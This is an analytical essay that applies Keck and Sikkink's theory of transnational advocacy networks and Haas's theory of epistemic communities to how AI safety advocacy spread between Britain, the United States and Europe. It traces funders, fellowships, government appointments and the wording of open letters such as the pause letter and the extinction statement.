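# Transnational advocacy networks and the cross-border spread of AI safety

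## Two theories of how ideas cross borders

A transnational advocacy network is a set of people and organisations who work internationally on an issue and who share values, a common discourse and a dense exchange of information and services. The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink defined the term this way in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), a study of how campaigners with very little formal power sometimes change what governments do. The main rival to their account is the theory of epistemic communities, which focuses on experts instead of campaigners. Peter Haas set it out in *Introduction* (1992), the opening article of a special issue of *International Organization*. Both theories try to explain how a belief that starts with a small group in one place ends up in government policy elsewhere.

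AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. It includes technical research and campaigns for government rules. Some of the people involved have scientific credentials and others organise protests, so either theory might describe how their ideas have spread.

### What holds an advocacy network together

Keck and Sikkink sort transnational networks by what binds their members. Multinational companies and banks cooperate out of economic interest. Scientists and other experts cooperate because they share causal ideas, or beliefs about cause and effect. Members of an advocacy network share principled ideas, or beliefs about right and wrong, and usually plead other people's causes.

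Keck and Sikkink count research and campaigning organisations, local social movements, charitable foundations, journalists, churches, trade unions and intellectuals as possible members of a network, along with parts of international organisations and governments. A sympathetic legislator, or a foreign ministry official who passes documents to campaigners and takes up their requests, can belong as fully as a human rights group does. The theory therefore does not place civil society on one side and the state on the other.

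The definition also requires dense exchange, which an outsider can check. Ten groups in ten countries that share an opinion form a network only when they trade testimony, money, staff, training and drafts often enough that what one group does depends on the rest.

Keck and Sikkink expect such networks to emerge on issues where three things are true:

1. The channels between domestic groups and their own government are blocked, or work so badly that using them settles nothing.
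2. Some activists, whom they call political entrepreneurs, believe that networking will further their campaigns and put work into building the links.
3. Conferences and other international contacts give these people places to meet and to keep in touch.

All three conditions may not have to hold at once. A blocked channel gives advocates a reason to go abroad, but entrepreneurs and conferences can also exist in countries where the government is willing to listen, and a network could presumably grow there for other reasons. I read the conditions as describing where networks are most likely, not as strict requirements.

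Members of an advocacy network have four main tactics. One of these, information politics, means producing credible information quickly and getting it to where it will have the most effect. Campaigners usually pair figures with testimony from people who suffered the harm. They depend on a reputation for accuracy, because officials are less willing to read the next report from a group that has exaggerated once. Much of their work is choosing a frame, a way of describing a problem that identifies what is wrong, who is responsible and what should be done. When campaigners in the 1970s began to write "female genital mutilation" where most people had written "female circumcision", they presented the practice as an act of violence rather than a custom.

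Symbolic politics means using symbols, stories and events to make a distant issue understandable. Keck and Sikkink's example comes from 1992, the five-hundredth anniversary of Columbus's first voyage, when Rigoberta Menchú, a Maya campaigner from Guatemala, won the Nobel Peace Prize. Indigenous rights groups used the coincidence to reach audiences who had never followed the subject.

Leverage politics means getting a stronger actor to press the government, company or international body whose conduct the network wants to change. The pressure can be material, as when a legislature ties aid or trade to human rights, or moral, as when publicity shames a government in front of others. Moral leverage works only if the target cares what those others think.

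Accountability politics means holding a government or company to commitments it has already made. The Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Accords in 1975 largely for their provisions on European borders, but the accords also contained human rights promises. The following year, dissidents in Moscow set up a group to monitor compliance, and they could now cite promises their government had signed when they criticized it.

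### The boomerang pattern and the Argentine case

The best-known part of the book is the boomerang pattern. A domestic group makes a demand, and its government refuses, ignores or represses it. The group sends information to allies abroad, who press their own governments or an international organisation, which then press the first government. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* describes the flow as local, then international, then local again. The domestic group gains access, money and leverage that it lacks at home, and its foreign allies can credibly claim to work alongside the people they speak for.

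Argentina after the military coup of March 1976 shows each step. The junta closed the ordinary routes of complaint, and families who asked courts and police stations about missing relatives got denials. Keck and Sikkink argue that the officers kidnapped and killed in secret, and denied all knowledge, because they had seen Chile's military rulers become international outcasts after open executions and mass imprisonment. The secrecy muted the foreign reaction for a while, and it also meant that the network most needed to supply information.

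Relatives, domestic human rights groups and exiles passed names and testimony to organisations abroad, above all Amnesty International, which sent a mission to Argentina in late 1976 and published its findings on the first anniversary of the coup. The report presented the disappearances as deliberate government policy. That spring, a group of mothers began gathering in the Plaza de Mayo, the square in front of the presidential palace. Their white headscarves later became one of the most widely recognised symbols of any human rights campaign.

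Foreign governments then took up the case. The Carter administration cut planned military aid to Argentina in 1977, and Congress passed a ban on military assistance that took effect in autumn 1978. According to Keck and Sikkink, early American action relied mainly on documentation from Amnesty and other non-governmental groups, and much less on embassy reporting. This matters because it links the pressure to the network's information, not just to a president who cared about human rights.

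The United States put pressure on Argentina by holding up export credit for turbines it wanted for a hydroelectric project. In September 1978 Vice President Walter Mondale met the junta's leader, Jorge Videla, in Rome, and the two sides agreed that the United States would release the credit if Argentina invited the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to inspect. The commission visited a year later and published a damning report in 1980, by which time disappearances had fallen sharply.

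It is unclear how much of the fall the network caused. By 1978 the junta had largely destroyed the armed groups it was fighting, along with a great many people who had never belonged to them, so it might have killed fewer people afterwards anyway. The invitation to the commission is better evidence of the network's influence, because it was a specific concession that followed a specific offer. Keck and Sikkink also compare Argentina with Mexico, where troops killed student protesters in 1968. The human rights network hardly existed then, and the outside world barely reacted. When groups abroad turned their attention to Mexico around 1990, its government, which was seeking a trade agreement with the United States, responded within months by creating a national human rights commission. Two countries are too few to settle the matter, but the comparison is some evidence that atrocities alone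 don't produce foreign pressure.

### Levels of influence, and the issues that travel

A campaign can succeed in one sense and fail in another, so Keck and Sikkink separate five levels of influence:

1. Creating an issue and getting it onto the agenda.
2. Changing the official positions that states and international organisations take.
3. Changing institutional procedures, for instance by winning a hearing, a reporting duty or a regular seat in consultations.
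4. Changing the policy of the target.
5. Changing actual behaviour.

They regard these as stages as well as types, since change at one level makes the later ones easier to reach. A government that has declared its support for a principle is more open to accountability politics than one that has stayed silent. But nothing guarantees the next step. Officials may sign a declaration because it requires little of them and reduces the pressure from a campaign, so a researcher who counts only declarations will overestimate the network's influence. In Argentina, the commission's visit was a procedural gain, while the number of people the security forces abducted measured behaviour.

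Keck and Sikkink also claim that advocacy networks have organised most effectively around bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially where a short and clear causal chain leads to someone responsible, and around denials of legal equality of opportunity. Torture fits the first description closely because it has an identifiable victim and an official who ordered it. Poverty harms far more people but fits the description badly, because it results from the workings of institutions and markets rather than from a single decision.

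Campaigners have some control over this, because they choose which story to tell. Keck and Sikkink found that tropical forest campaigners did better when they talked about the people living there, not only the trees. The campaign against Nestlé, the Swiss food company, likewise explained infant deaths with a short causal story, in which the company marketed formula to mothers who had only dirty water to mix it with. Such retelling has limits, though, because a future harm has no victims who can testify yet, and a harm with many causes has no obvious culprit.

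### Haas: uncertainty, interpretation and institutions

An epistemic community, as Haas defines it, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a particular domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy there. The members may come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists. They have four things in common:

1. Normative and principled beliefs, which give them a reason grounded in values for acting together.
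2. Causal beliefs, which they derive from analysing the problems in their field and use to connect possible policies with outcomes.
3. Notions of validity, meaning criteria internal to the group for weighing and testing knowledge.
4. A common policy enterprise, a set of practices for the problems to which they direct their professional competence, presumably because they believe human welfare will benefit.

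Values stand first on that list. Keck and Sikkink's sorting, with experts under causal ideas and advocates under principled ones, can give the impression that experts have no cause of their own. For Haas they do have one, and what sets them apart is the combination of shared values with shared causal beliefs. He lays out the possibilities roughly as follows:

| | Shared causal beliefs | No shared causal beliefs |
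|---|---|---|
| **Shared principled beliefs** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| **No shared principled beliefs** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, agencies and bureaucratic coalitions |

Under this scheme, economists as a whole are a profession, but Keynesians may form an epistemic community because they agree on how an economy works and what governments should do about it. In the special issue's case on the politics of whaling, the whale scientists were the epistemic community, the managers of the whaling industry were an economic interest group, and the environmentalists were a lobbying coalition.

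Haas adds a behavioural test. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, but an interest group would not. The test is demanding and hard to apply, because nobody can observe how the experts react until such evidence appears. Haas gives related examples of people who kept their professional judgement separate from other pressures. C. Everett Koop, the United States Surgeon General, personally opposed abortion but refused to oppose it publicly on medical grounds, and atmospheric scientists employed by a company stood by their findings even when these conflicted with its immediate economic needs.

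The causal chain runs from uncertainty to interpretation to institutions. Uncertainty arises when governments depend heavily on each other's choices, or when an action has many consequences that officials can only partly estimate. Damage to the ozone layer was such a problem because the layer was invisible and miles above the ground, the threat was hypothesised, and there was no familiar rule of thumb for dealing with it. Officials often fail to notice how little they understand, and it may take a crisis before they seek advice. Sometimes the shock comes from the experts' own findings, once newspapers report them.

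The experts then supply an interpretation, an account of how a physical or social process works and what would follow from acting on it. They can use it to tell a government which options are not viable, and can even change what the government believes its interests are. Politicians still choose, but from fewer options. Haas studies the experts' political influence and does not claim that the remaining options are the right ones. The knowledge that members of an epistemic community agree on may turn out to be false. He concedes that leaders also consult experts to justify a policy they already wanted or to have somebody to blame. Even then, the advisers may move policy in a direction the leaders had not planned.

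The community's influence lasts because its members take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, and their way of seeing the problem becomes part of how those bodies work. Modern states have many such posts. Haas cites a count of about 850 ministries in 70 independent countries around 1950, and 2,500 in 140 countries by 1975. Ideas cross borders through conferences, journals, joint research and informal contacts. They also spread through governments, when officials persuaded by the experts in one country influence officials in another.

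Experts' influence has limits. Haas reports that studies of American science policy had found that scientists had, at best, ambiguous, small and short-lived effects, and that when experts split into factions, decisions tend to be made on political grounds. Even when experts agree, countries may not cooperate. In talks on international commodity arrangements, the new consensus was that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the attempt at coordination collapsed.

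Demonstrating influence by Haas's method is therefore fairly laborious. A researcher must identify the community's members, use early publications and testimony to establish what they believed, trace their dealings with officials, and look for credible alternatives that their advice closed off. Haas also calls for comparing countries where the community was active with countries where it was not, and the periods before and after its activity.

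Keck and Sikkink's campaigners could use much of the same material, and a single scientific report might serve both kinds of network. The two theories differ on why a government changes course. In the advocacy account, the government usually knows what it is doing and would like to continue, but gives way because people who share a set of values have made continuing expensive or embarrassing. In Haas's account, the government does not know what to do and follows advice because it recognises the advisers' knowledge.

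## The people, money and organisations that link countries

Neither theory can explain anything about AI safety unless the people involved have ties to each other, including across borders. Keck and Sikkink's definition lists three such ties: shared values, a common discourse and a dense exchange of information and services. The reporters who traced links between AI safety groups did not use that definition, so fitting their findings to it takes some interpretation.

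### Three ties of uneven strength

Shared values are easiest to find at the centre of the network. Much of the money and many of the people come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members rank preventing human extinction among their highest priorities, since extinction would also rule out every later generation. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023) counted senior people at the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind among the movement's adherents. Some of them had signed a letter that May, organised by an American charity, the Center for AI Safety, warning of a risk of extinction from AI.

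People who share that fear still disagree about how closely to work with AI companies. Andrea Miotti, then at the AI safety company Conjecture and later head of the campaign group ControlAI, complained in 2023 that one branch of the movement had become subservient to AI developers. Luke Kemp, an affiliate of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had reservations about seconding staff from such centres into government, because of their ties to the companies that government would regulate. The groups Keck and Sikkink studied had similar arguments about tactics and independence.

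Groups further from the centre of the network share fewer values. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on risks from technology, helped coordinate a declaration of 34 principles on AI. According to Dawn, its supporters included the conservative media figure Steve Bannon, the American Federation of Teachers, the progressive group Public Citizen, several faith organisations and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. They agreed on demands such as labels for AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. They can hardly be said to share principled beliefs in any deeper sense, so "coalition" is probably the better word for this outer group.

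The second tie, a common discourse, is fairly clear. Insiders in both London and Washington speak of "x-risk" (existential risk) and "alignment" (how well an AI system's behaviour matches human values). They have also put forward similar policies. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the American think tank RAND, was circulating a plan to require developers of advanced AI to get a licence. In July two British groups, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, worked with staff from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft on a paper that explored the same idea. Similar proposals three months apart suggest a shared discourse, though they don't show who took the idea from whom. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing in June 2023 because it looked to him like picking winners.

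BlueDot Impact, which has funding from an effective altruist charity, teaches newcomers the discourse through an introductory course on extreme risks from AI. In 2023 Chiara Gerosa, who also worked in support of the British government's AI taskforce, helped teach the course to a group of policy professionals.

Dense exchange is the hardest tie to establish and matters most for a claim about countries. The best example is from September 2023, when the taskforce announced four partner organisations. Effective altruist donors funded three of them. One was the Center for AI Safety, which had been collecting signatures for its letter four months earlier. Another was ARC Evals (since renamed METR), an American project that tests whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. American charities were thus supplying expertise to a British government body, and an American foundation was helping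 to fund the charities.

### The main funder

That foundation was Open Philanthropy, which draws most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to its Wikipedia article, and GiveWell, a charity evaluator that has long worked with it, now uses the new name.

Politico traced most of the grants in the table below. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (late 2025) reported the last one, from Good Ventures, the couple's own foundation.

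| Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for work on AI safety | $30 million | 2017 |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University | $55 million | before its 2019 launch |
| CSET | $42 million | 2021 |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for policy fellowships | nearly $3 million | 2022 |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | late 2022 |
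| RAND, for research on risks from advanced AI | $5.5 million | April 2023 |
| RAND, for research on biosecurity | $10 million | May 2023 |
| Horizon | $11.8 million | 2023 |

Every recipient in the table is American, so the table alone is evidence of a network in Washington, not one between countries. The reported links to Britain are smaller. David Krueger, a Cambridge professor who joined the taskforce as a researcher, had received $1 million from Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype, is a better example of a donor who connects the two countries. He co-founded the Cambridge centre where Kemp works. His Survival and Flourishing Fund was the main funder of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London and also gave $3.25 million to the American organisation that ran ARC Evals.

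Spending has since grown a great deal. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a comparison of grantmakers on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Coefficient Giving at $400 million and 226 grants for AI safety in 2025, with the equivalent of 70 full-time staff working on the subject. It lists Longview Philanthropy, another grantmaker, at $60 million, with 13 staff. The bulletin forecasts $1 billion from Coefficient Giving in 2026. According to the bulletin, some money may be counted more than once because funders sometimes give to or through each other, but this probably doesn't change the overall picture much.

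### Careers that cross into government

Officials can belong to an advocacy network too, and Britain in 2023 had several possible examples. In March the government dismissed existential risks as unlikely in its white paper on AI. In April Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had backed Anthropic, Conjecture and other AI companies, published an article in the Financial Times warning of a race to "God-like AI". By June he was chairing the government's new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million to spend. The government had first intended the taskforce to build up Britain's own AI capability. Under Hogarth it put new emphasis on safety and became the Frontier AI Taskforce.

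Its staff and advisers came partly from research groups that already worked on catastrophic risk. Krueger was one of two researchers to join in September, and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, became an adviser. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of Krueger's doctoral students, had been advising the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology since April. Before the Bletchley summit that November, Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, was arranging to work in the same department one day a week. People also moved from government to research groups. Markus Anderljung had been a specialist adviser to the Cabinet Office before he became head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

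Officials also openly recruited from the movement. In June 2023 Matt Clifford, who was preparing the summit for the prime minister, spoke at an effective altruism conference in London and encouraged people who cared about AI safety to join the government, either directly or on secondment. The taskforce's job advertisement appeared on the movement's online forum. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in 2025. A permanent body like this gives people from the research groups somewhere to work after the summit that prompted the hiring.

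In the United States the main channel was a fellowship run by Horizon, which places people with technical knowledge in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, and pays their salaries under a 1970 law that allows nonprofits to do so. In October 2023 Politico counted more than a dozen fellows. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had one working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI companies, also had one, who had come directly from OpenAI. By late 2025, according to the Washington Examiner, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and many fellows went on to permanent government jobs.

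Horizon connects researchers to the American government, but these reports don't show it connecting one country to another. The same is true of Jason Matheny, perhaps the best-connected person in the American accounts. He was the founding director of CSET, then oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House, and then became chief executive of RAND. In September 2023 he also became a trustee of the body Anthropic set up to look after its long-term public benefit.

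The Future of Life Institute links the United States and Europe more directly because it employs people in both, so it can take an argument from one to the other without first finding a foreign ally. In 2023 it published the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, which drew more than 30,000 signatures. It can still campaign within a single country, as it did in March 2026 with an $8 million advertising campaign aimed at voters in five American states.

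### What Politico documented, and what it implied

Most of the detail about 2023 comes from two Politico investigations, one on London in September and one on Washington in October. Both established who worked where and who paid, but offered much weaker evidence on whether this changed any decisions.

Politico documented the appointments, grants and recruitment in London. It also obtained a memo in which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience described presenting the July paper on frontier AI at 10 Downing Street to the prime minister's special advisers and two senior civil servants. In September the government announced that its summit would concentrate on frontier AI. The reporters implied that the movement had helped to change the government's emphasis since March, and the order of events is consistent with that. But during the same months, public interest in ChatGPT was intense and Rishi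 Sunak was in frequent contact with the heads of AI companies. Nobody quoted in the article described a decision that depended on the memo or the meeting.

The British government disputed that effective altruism had influenced its AI policy. A spokesperson said that officials had heard a broad range of views, that the taskforce was concerned with AI's benefits as well as its risks, and that Clifford was not part of the core movement. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies as an effective altruist, said that groups like his had petitioned the government for years and that he was not sure they had become any better at it. In his view, the world had got worse and ministers had become more willing to listen.

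The Washington investigation cited photographs showing at least two of the fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023, and an Open Philanthropy web page that listed drafting legislation among the tasks fellows would do. Politico also had an email in which Alstott claimed to have shared his licensing plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the document was not final.

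Politico's sources inferred from this that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant dangers and away from present harms such as bias, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would benefit. The evidence for steering was weak. Heinrich's office said the senator made his own decisions, Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and the fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked mostly on a semiconductor law. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. However, Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 stating that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also welcomed ideological diversity and didn't require any particular worldview.

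The suggestion that companies would benefit was based on personal and financial ties. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, an Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's board, and the foundation's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Moskovitz promised to put any returns back into philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said that the 2017 grant to OpenAI bought no shares and that the board member had no financial interest in Anthropic. He also argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies most. Many AI experts disputed this, because large companies can best afford to comply.

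Some later coverage also exaggerated the claims. In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence" and that its fellows were directly influencing AI policy. Politico had taken many of the placements from Horizon's own website, so they were hardly covert. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, argued more narrowly and more convincingly that paying fellows through an intermediary could hide their ultimate funder, and that Congress should have full disclosure.

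### A rich cause in a theory of the weak

A theory about weak campaigners may not fit AI safety, which has a billionaire patron, staff in ministries and friends inside the companies its campaigners want to regulate. The mothers in the Plaza de Mayo could not pay a Senate aide's salary, and nobody invited them to brief the president's advisers. Describing the AI safety movement as powerless may flatter it, and may also hide how it works. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who studies present harms, told Politico that her own side was outgunned, and that the effective altruists were more organised, more uniform in their ideology and better coordinated.

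The theory can reasonably account for part of this. Keck and Sikkink list foundations and parts of governments among the possible members of a network, and the Ford Foundation paid for human rights work in Latin America during the period they studied. A network can have money and still lack formal power. Neither Moskovitz nor Horizon can vote on a bill or issue a regulation. Their opponents are rich too. Lazzaro noted that five technology companies spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the American federal government in 2022. That figure isn't directly comparable with Open Philanthropy's grants, many of which pay for research, but it makes the network's targets hard to describe as defenceless.

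Scholars of advocacy also no longer assume that campaigners are poor. In *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy*, Hall, Reiners and colleagues (2025) describe private law firms, consultancies and corporations that have entered the field with trained staff and elite contacts. They treat this as a change in who does advocacy, and ask who inside a network sets its agenda and whom it leaves out.

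Wealth doesn't disqualify AI safety from being a transnational advocacy network, but I don't think that settles the objection. The definition can easily include a rich foundation, but the theory's explanation of how networks succeed is then harder to sustain. If a senator adopts a proposal because a fellow in the office understood the subject and wrote the first draft, nobody has shamed the government or brought in a stronger ally. The proposal succeeded through access, and Keck and Sikkink's four tactics do little more to explain its success.

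Motive is another difficulty, because the theory distinguishes shared principles from economic interests. When a donor believes in AI safety and also owns part of Anthropic, which presents itself as the safe AI company, his principles and his interests may both lead him to support the same policy, and an outsider cannot tell which he is following. Evidence that he had backed a rule that would cost Anthropic money would help to show that he was acting on principle. His promise to give away the returns helps somewhat, but he would still have the influence that comes with the investment.

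Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, had a similar worry about disarmament campaigners, who have far less money. They prefer the term "issue-network", meaning a set of transnational actors who work on related issues, because it doesn't assume that shared values hold the members together. Campaigners also have careers to build and organisations to keep going. Caution about assuming shared values seems at least as necessary for AI safety, which has fellowships and well-funded think tanks.

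### Who is poorly connected

Even in Washington, some groups working on AI were outside the network. In September 2023 several civil society groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and the Algorithmic Justice League, held their own Capitol Hill briefing on AI and civil rights, Politico reported. Raji saw them as a loose alliance. The division between such groups and the network can change, since Public Citizen signed the Future of Life Institute's declaration in 2026.

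The distance is much greater for groups in poorer countries. The civil society alliance CIVICUS surveyed organisations around the world for its 2026 report, *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*. Only 17 per cent of respondents said they try to influence how others develop, deploy or regulate AI, while about a third said they would like to. Respondents in Uganda and Tanzania lacked staff who understood the technology. Others could not attend the AI summits or United Nations discussions because of travel costs and visa rules, or found that the meetings were conducted in English. A group in South Sudan cited poor internet connections, which also limit remote participation.

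Most of these organisations work on surveillance, policing and free expression, and might not join an AI safety network even if invited. But the survey also suggests that funding affects who can take part. Disha Verma, who works on technology policy in India, told CIVICUS that there was plenty of money for people who wanted to build an AI safety institute or set limits for AI, but not for researchers who asked whether a public service needed AI at all. This is only one interview, and she did not name a funder. If she is right, policymakers abroad will hear mostly from people who accept that governments should adopt AI and argue only about how to make it safe.

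AI safety is also only partly comparable to the Argentine case. In Argentina, the people with the most to lose supplied the testimony, and groups in richer countries passed it on. The reported AI safety links are mainly between wealthy institutions in Britain and the United States.

### What a proper measurement would need

Lists of grants and job changes show that ties exist, but not that they are dense. If a foundation funds nine grantees that never deal with each other, only 20 per cent of the possible pairs among the ten organisations are linked (nine of 45), and the whole structure depends on the foundation. Keck and Sikkink's definition also requires exchange among the members.

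Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen studied six disarmament campaigns, from landmines in the 1990s to autonomous weapons in the 2010s. For each campaign, they recorded the hyperlinks between the official partners' websites and used these links to calculate how central each organisation was. They then interviewed people at the most central organisations, asked them who else mattered, and used LinkedIn and other public profiles to follow people's careers from one campaign to the next.

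Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen found the same organisations, and often the same people, at the centre of each campaign. Of the eight groups that first steered the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, seven had been closely involved in the landmines campaign or had leaders who had been, and several had never worked on autonomous weapons. They call such people "issue-professionals", meaning specialists who stay with a subject while they change employers. Richard Moyes, for example, wanted to campaign on explosive weapons, found little support at his organisation, and left in 2011 to co-found another, which went on to lead that campaign. Matheny and Whittlestone also look like issue-professionals, though this is a resemblance rather than a research finding.

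In the disarmament study, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom had the highest hyperlink centrality score in the killer robots campaign, yet its disarmament website was overwhelmingly about nuclear weapons. A group can be central in a hyperlink network while doing little of the campaign's work, so the interviews are necessary.

To apply the method to AI safety, researchers would need a list of organisations that did not come from a funder's grant database, since a list from that source would automatically put the funder at the centre of the network. They would need to record grants, staff moves, joint papers and shared events as separate kinds of tie, and date each tie to see whether it existed before the policy it supposedly influenced. They would also have to count cross-border ties separately from domestic ones. Politico's articles and the funders' tables provide raw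 material for this work but do not measure the network. A fair comparison would also include rights-based groups, such as the 150 that worked together in Europe on the EU's AI Act. Researchers could then use the data to check Raji's claim that the effective altruists are much better coordinated than their critics.

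## How the wording of the warning spread

Public statements have dates and exact wording, so they are often more useful than grants or job changes for tracing contact between groups. A shared word is weak evidence of contact, because two groups with the same worry may describe it the same way without having met. Copying is more likely when the matching passage is long or unusual, one text is clearly older, and the later writers could have read it. None of the campaigners cited Keck and Sikkink, so treating their letters as information politics and symbolic politics is an interpretation.

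### Five texts

American charities organised four of the five best-known warnings. The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) and the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), and it helped coordinate *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which a coalition drew up in New Orleans. The Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. Governments negotiated the fifth, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

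| Text | Date | Signatories | Extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | 22 March 2023 | 31,810 people | "an out-of-control race to develop and deploy ever more powerful digital minds" |
| Extinction statement | 30 May 2023 | more than 350 people at launch | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" |
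| Superintelligence statement | 22 October 2025 | more than 700 people at launch, later 134,015 | "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | 4 March 2026 | 908 people and 313 organisations | "broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably" |

Only the May 2023 statement is mainly about extinction. In the pause letter, the institute wrote about losing control of civilisation and about machines that might replace people. The strongest term the governments at Bletchley used was "catastrophic". In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum gave their wording a "B+" and noted that it did not go as far as extinction. Extinction came last in a list of concerns printed beneath the 2025 statement, after lost jobs, lost freedoms and national security. The word does not appear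 in the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

Campaigners came to demand much more while saying less about the outcome they feared most. The six-month pause proposed in March 2023 would have covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. The extinction statement contained no specific demand. By October 2025, the Future of Life Institute wanted a prohibition with no end date.

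### From open letters to an official speech

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter spread quickly. The institute offered it in French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese, and the South African news site Daily Maverick reprinted it on 30 March 2023 as *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge*. In Canada, the research institute Mila announced that its founder had signed in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, which repeated the letter's phrase about an out-of-control race. Both Daily Maverick and Mila credited the Future of Life Institute. Such coverage is evidence of reach, which is a large part of information politics, but an editor can print a letter without agreeing with any of it.

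The institute also compared warnings about AI to earlier warnings about the atomic bomb. *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (Akhil, 2023), in the institute's newsletter of 31 March, explained why the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition were still relevant. Scientists who had worked on the bomb wrote both in 1945 to argue against using it on Japan without warning. The comparison presents AI researchers as alarmed by what they have built. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety made a similar comparison when it ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which readers already feared.

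Center director Dan Hendrycks kept the text to one sentence to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. Supporters who announced the statement on the forum LessWrong, in *Statement on AI Extinction*, hoped to bring the subject further into the "overton window", the range of views people can express without seeming extreme. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories, including top executives from three leading AI companies. British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak shared the statement online and wrote that his government was looking at it very carefully.

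The clearest case of copying came fifteen weeks later, on 13 September 2023, when European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen read the whole sentence to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address*, the Commission's most important annual speech. She credited "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" and did not name the center, the American charity that had published the sentence in May. This is influence at Keck and Sikkink's first level, getting an issue onto the agenda, and perhaps the beginning of the second, a change in official positions.

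A contributor to an Italian mailing list called the quotation a textbook case of regulatory capture, in *La Presidente von der Leyen e il "rischio di estinzione da IA"*. Executives had signed the sentence, but von der Leyen's use of it doesn't fit the accusation well. She went on to propose a global scientific panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change, and to urge Parliament to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible. The Act would place legal duties on the executives' companies. The Commission had proposed it well before the center wrote its sentence, so von der Leyen was using a new argument for a policy she already supported.

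Campaigners also copied from each other. The 2023 preamble, which AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter* quotes at length, begins its explanation with "The succinct statement below aims to". In 2025 the Future of Life Institute wrote "The succinct statement above aims to". Few people would independently call their own statement succinct in the same place and for the same purpose. The Center for AI Safety also described the 2025 statement as building on its own earlier one in *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

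The 2025 statement and the Pro-Human AI Declaration share an even longer passage, but the institute was involved in both, so the match shows continuity more than diffusion. The 2026 declaration changed one word, so that scientists would only have to agree that developers *can* build superintelligence safely, not that they *will*. This makes the condition easier to meet, whether or not the drafters intended it.

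The wording reached new groups when unions, churches and others endorsed it, though not everyone accepted it as written. In a supplement, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions, supported the "spirit" of the principles, added eight policies on work and warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable.

### How "frontier AI" became an official term

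During preparations for the Bletchley summit, Jack Stilgoe, a British academic who studies responsible innovation, complained that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI" and that the government had let the industry set the agenda. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, asked him for a source. Brigitte Nerlich then searched news and journal databases for the phrase and published the results in *Frontier AI* (Making Science Public, 2023).

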